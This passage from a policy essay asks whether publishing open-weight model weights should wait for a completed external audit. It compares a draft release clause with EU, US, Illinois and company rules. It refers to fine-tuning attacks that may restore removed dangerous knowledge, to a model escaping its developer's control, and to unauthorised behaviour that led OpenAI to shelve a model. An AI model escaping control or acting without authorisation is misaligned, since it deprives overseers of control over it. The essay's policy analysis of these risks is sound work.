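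Under the draft, a model does not pass just because nobody has reported by the deadline. Passing the model by default would reward a developer for supplying slow equipment or answering the evaluator's questions late, although it would appeal to developers by giving them a definite date.

Now suppose that the developer trains the model for another week and changes the weights on day 50. The new files don't match the fingerprints, so the developer can't publish them under the clause. The draft handles this part well, but it doesn't say what the evaluator has to repeat, and the two sides would have to negotiate that under pressure. It needs another sentence:

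*If the weights change, the evaluator repeats the fixed tests and its strongest attacks on the new files; after new unlearning or a repair, it also gets 20 business days for a new search.*

An unclear result is harder to deal with. Suppose the model scores 7 points above the control on 868 held-out questions, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. If the clause's only rule were to block release at a measured gap of 10 points or more, this model could be released. Under item 6 the result is "no verdict", so the audit is complete but the model has not passed.

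The evaluator could settle this by asking four times as many questions. That would halve the margin to less than 2.5 points, and a gap that stayed at 7 would then pass. But the evaluator would have to write about 2,600 more questions on facts that can't be inferred from one another, which may be impossible for a narrow subject. Meanwhile, the developer can serve the model through its own API, since the clause restricts only publication of the weights.

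### Which existing rules make a release wait

None of the main rules and promises in force in December 2026 contains all eight parts. The EU Code comes closest.

| Rule or promise | Status in December 2026 | Does a single release wait for a finished external audit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for developers that signed | Yes, unless an exemption applies, but the model doesn't have to pass |
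| White House testing framework | Finalised in August, voluntary | No |
| White House accord | Signed in September, voluntary | No, auditors check the company's controls |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | No, the audits are annual |
| Anthropic's policy of February 2026 | The company's own rules | No |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One decision about one model | No, it followed internal tests |

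### The EU Code

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory can release a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale risks from the most capable models, including help with biological weapons. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must hold back or restrict the model, add protections and assess it again. The full assessment, including external evaluations, must come before the model goes on the market.

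The developer still makes the decision, because the Code requires a completed audit but not a passed one. The developer defines its own levels of risk and judges whether the model has reached them. Even if an external evaluator refuted a removal claim, the developer could decide that the overall risk was acceptable. It would then have to explain in its Model Report, a document for the EU's AI Office, whether and how the evaluator's input informed the decision.

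The first of two exemptions from external evaluation covers a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed. It requires that there be no materially different risk scenario. This should be difficult to claim when a developer publishes the weights of a similar model but kept the earlier model's weights private, because anyone can retrain published weights, which is a materially different scenario by any ordinary reading.

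The second exemption applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The exemption is reasonable for a small change to a model already in use, but it lets a release go ahead when evaluators are in short supply, whereas the draft clause would hold it back.

The reporting deadline leaves another gap. Under Samwald and colleagues' code, a signatory normally gives the AI Office the Model Report by the time of release, but it can send the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it supplies an interim version at once. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the test results or the external evaluators' reports. For an open-weight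 model, the AI Office might therefore first read those reports three weeks after people began downloading the weights. Even when the full report arrives by release, the signatory doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve it.

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and what counts as sufficient depends on how the developer will distribute the model. If a developer plans to publish the weights and its risk decision depends on knowledge removal, a test that doesn't include retraining would be hard to defend. But the Code doesn't specify how much training to use, so two developers could run very different relearning tests and both say they had complied. It also lists holding back the weights at first as a possible protection.

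### Open-weight models under the AI Act

Open-weight developers can't avoid these duties by choosing an open licence. Article 53 of the AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act's recitals also count offering a model for direct download as placing it on the market. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

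Size may matter more than the licence. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b in 2.1 million GPU-hours. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that comes to:

2.1 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

This is less than a third of the threshold. The estimate is rough, and computing done for other parts of the model's development might also count toward the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. But an open-weight model like the one in the earlier case could fall outside the Code's safety chapter, even though OpenAI thought it worth testing whether fine-tuning could make that model dangerous.

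### The White House framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It told US agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. OpenAI said that week that it would comply, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

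Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, enough for four adaptive rounds in the illustrative schedule. But 30 days is the maximum, with no minimum, and the framework is about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model could complete the process without anyone checking whether retraining restores its knowledge of biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary structure leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

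The framework is also hard to compare with the eight parts because the White House kept it secret. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the document, but did not disclose the text, metrics or starting date. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview that other companies received. A rule about waiting would matter most to these developers.

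Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set the standard for which models the framework covers and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch mistakes. A release condition would have the same problem if the person who chose the score that blocks release also decided whether the model had reached it.

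### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest.

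The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. An auditor could find a company's procedures for testing knowledge removal sensible without retraining any model to see whether the removal had worked. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to wait for the auditor before releasing a model.

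The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These deadlines are for setting up the system, and models released in the meantime don't have to wait for it. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies do what they signed up to do.

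The accord could still help someone drafting a release condition. By February 2027 each of the six companies should have an external auditor and an independent board committee, both of which the draft clause needs. The companies would also have to promise not to publish the weights until the auditor has reported on them.

### Illinois and a federal proposal

Unlike the accord, Illinois' SB 315 makes audits a legal duty, with one required each year from 2028. A yearly audit doesn't by itself delay a release. If an auditor finished in January and the developer published an open-weight model in March, the next audit might not examine that model until ten months after the first downloads. That audit could still improve the developer's procedures for later models.

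Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws on external evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and have to report an imminent serious risk within 72 hours.

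Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could block a release, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. According to Baker Botts, the model would have to pose a foreseeable danger, in the near future, of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A failed relearning test would probably not be enough, because it shows that a safeguard doesn't work, and the department would still have to show what people could do with the recovered knowledge. A condition the developer set for itself could stop the release on much less evidence.

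### What companies have promised and done

A company can also bind itself voluntarily, but it can usually rewrite the commitment when keeping it becomes difficult. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change may be defensible, since a pause by one company does little if others carry on, but Anthropic was able to make it because the promise was its own.

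Companies also sometimes hold models back when no rule requires it. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision among the year's safety incidents. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The decision is good evidence that a developer will give up a planned launch after a bad test. However, the test was internal, and OpenAI could have released the model anyway without breaking any commitment to an outsider.

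Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is harder to classify. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains that the company postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Several headlines described this as a six-week delay to a model's release. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

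Of the eight parts, the announcement includes a delay and a decision-maker, but no published test, budget or result that would block release. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't verify that the delay happened, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

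That detail suggests a way to make a voluntary condition harder to drop. A developer could put it in a contract with the evaluator, or state it to investors, instead of keeping it only in a policy the developer can amend. The developer could still break the condition, but would then face consequences beyond bad publicity.

### The case for and against waiting

The argument for making release wait for the audit is strongest for open weights, because a twelve-week delay is temporary and a developer can't undo a mistaken release.

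Making release wait for the audit also gives the developer a reason to fix testing problems quickly. If the launch date is fixed, a day lost to a broken interface shortens the evaluator's time, but if the launch depends on the audit, it delays the launch. The evaluator is also under less pressure to guess. The developer has to choose the score that would block release before anyone has seen the results, so it can't lower the standard to fit them.

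Critics can reasonably object that a slow evaluator would gain a veto. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the draft clause, a slow evaluator could add up to 35 business days, or seven weeks, to a twelve-week window. The standby evaluator and the fixed fee limit this power but don't remove it. Selling access through an API in the meantime would reduce the cost of waiting, but that cost could still be large for a developer whose business depends on publishing weights first.

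Evaluators are also scarce, and the American government's testing centre is small. If every release had to wait for a 60-day audit, there would be a long queue, and large developers might book the best evaluators years ahead. A better rule would require the audit only for open-weight models whose safety depends on knowledge removal. There are probably few of these each year, and other releases could go ahead after shorter tests.

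There may also be evaluators nobody has asked yet. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards for frontier models. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on the developers for money. The proposal concerns cyber capabilities, and the Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and resources. It is uncertain whether the centres could also run relearning tests on biological knowledge, but a practice audit of a model that is already public would be a cheap way to find out.

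The most difficult objection concerns developers who don't sign. If one company waits and another publishes an equally capable model without any knowledge removal, the first company has lost months for little public benefit. One response is to let the condition lapse once a comparable open-weight model exists, since waiting would then achieve little. But this needs a strict definition of "comparable", which someone other than the developer should apply. Otherwise each developer could point to the last release, and the standard would fall a little every time. Anthropic's exception for companies without a significant lead has the same weakness, because almost no company has such a lead in a close race.

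A legal requirement would deal with this better than a promise, since it would cover every developer that offers a model in the market, though not weights that people download from elsewhere. The AI Act already requires developers who haven't signed the Code to assess risks, and the European Commission could build on that duty. Its guidance on open-weight models could ask that the AI Office receive the external evaluators' reports before developers release the weights to the public.
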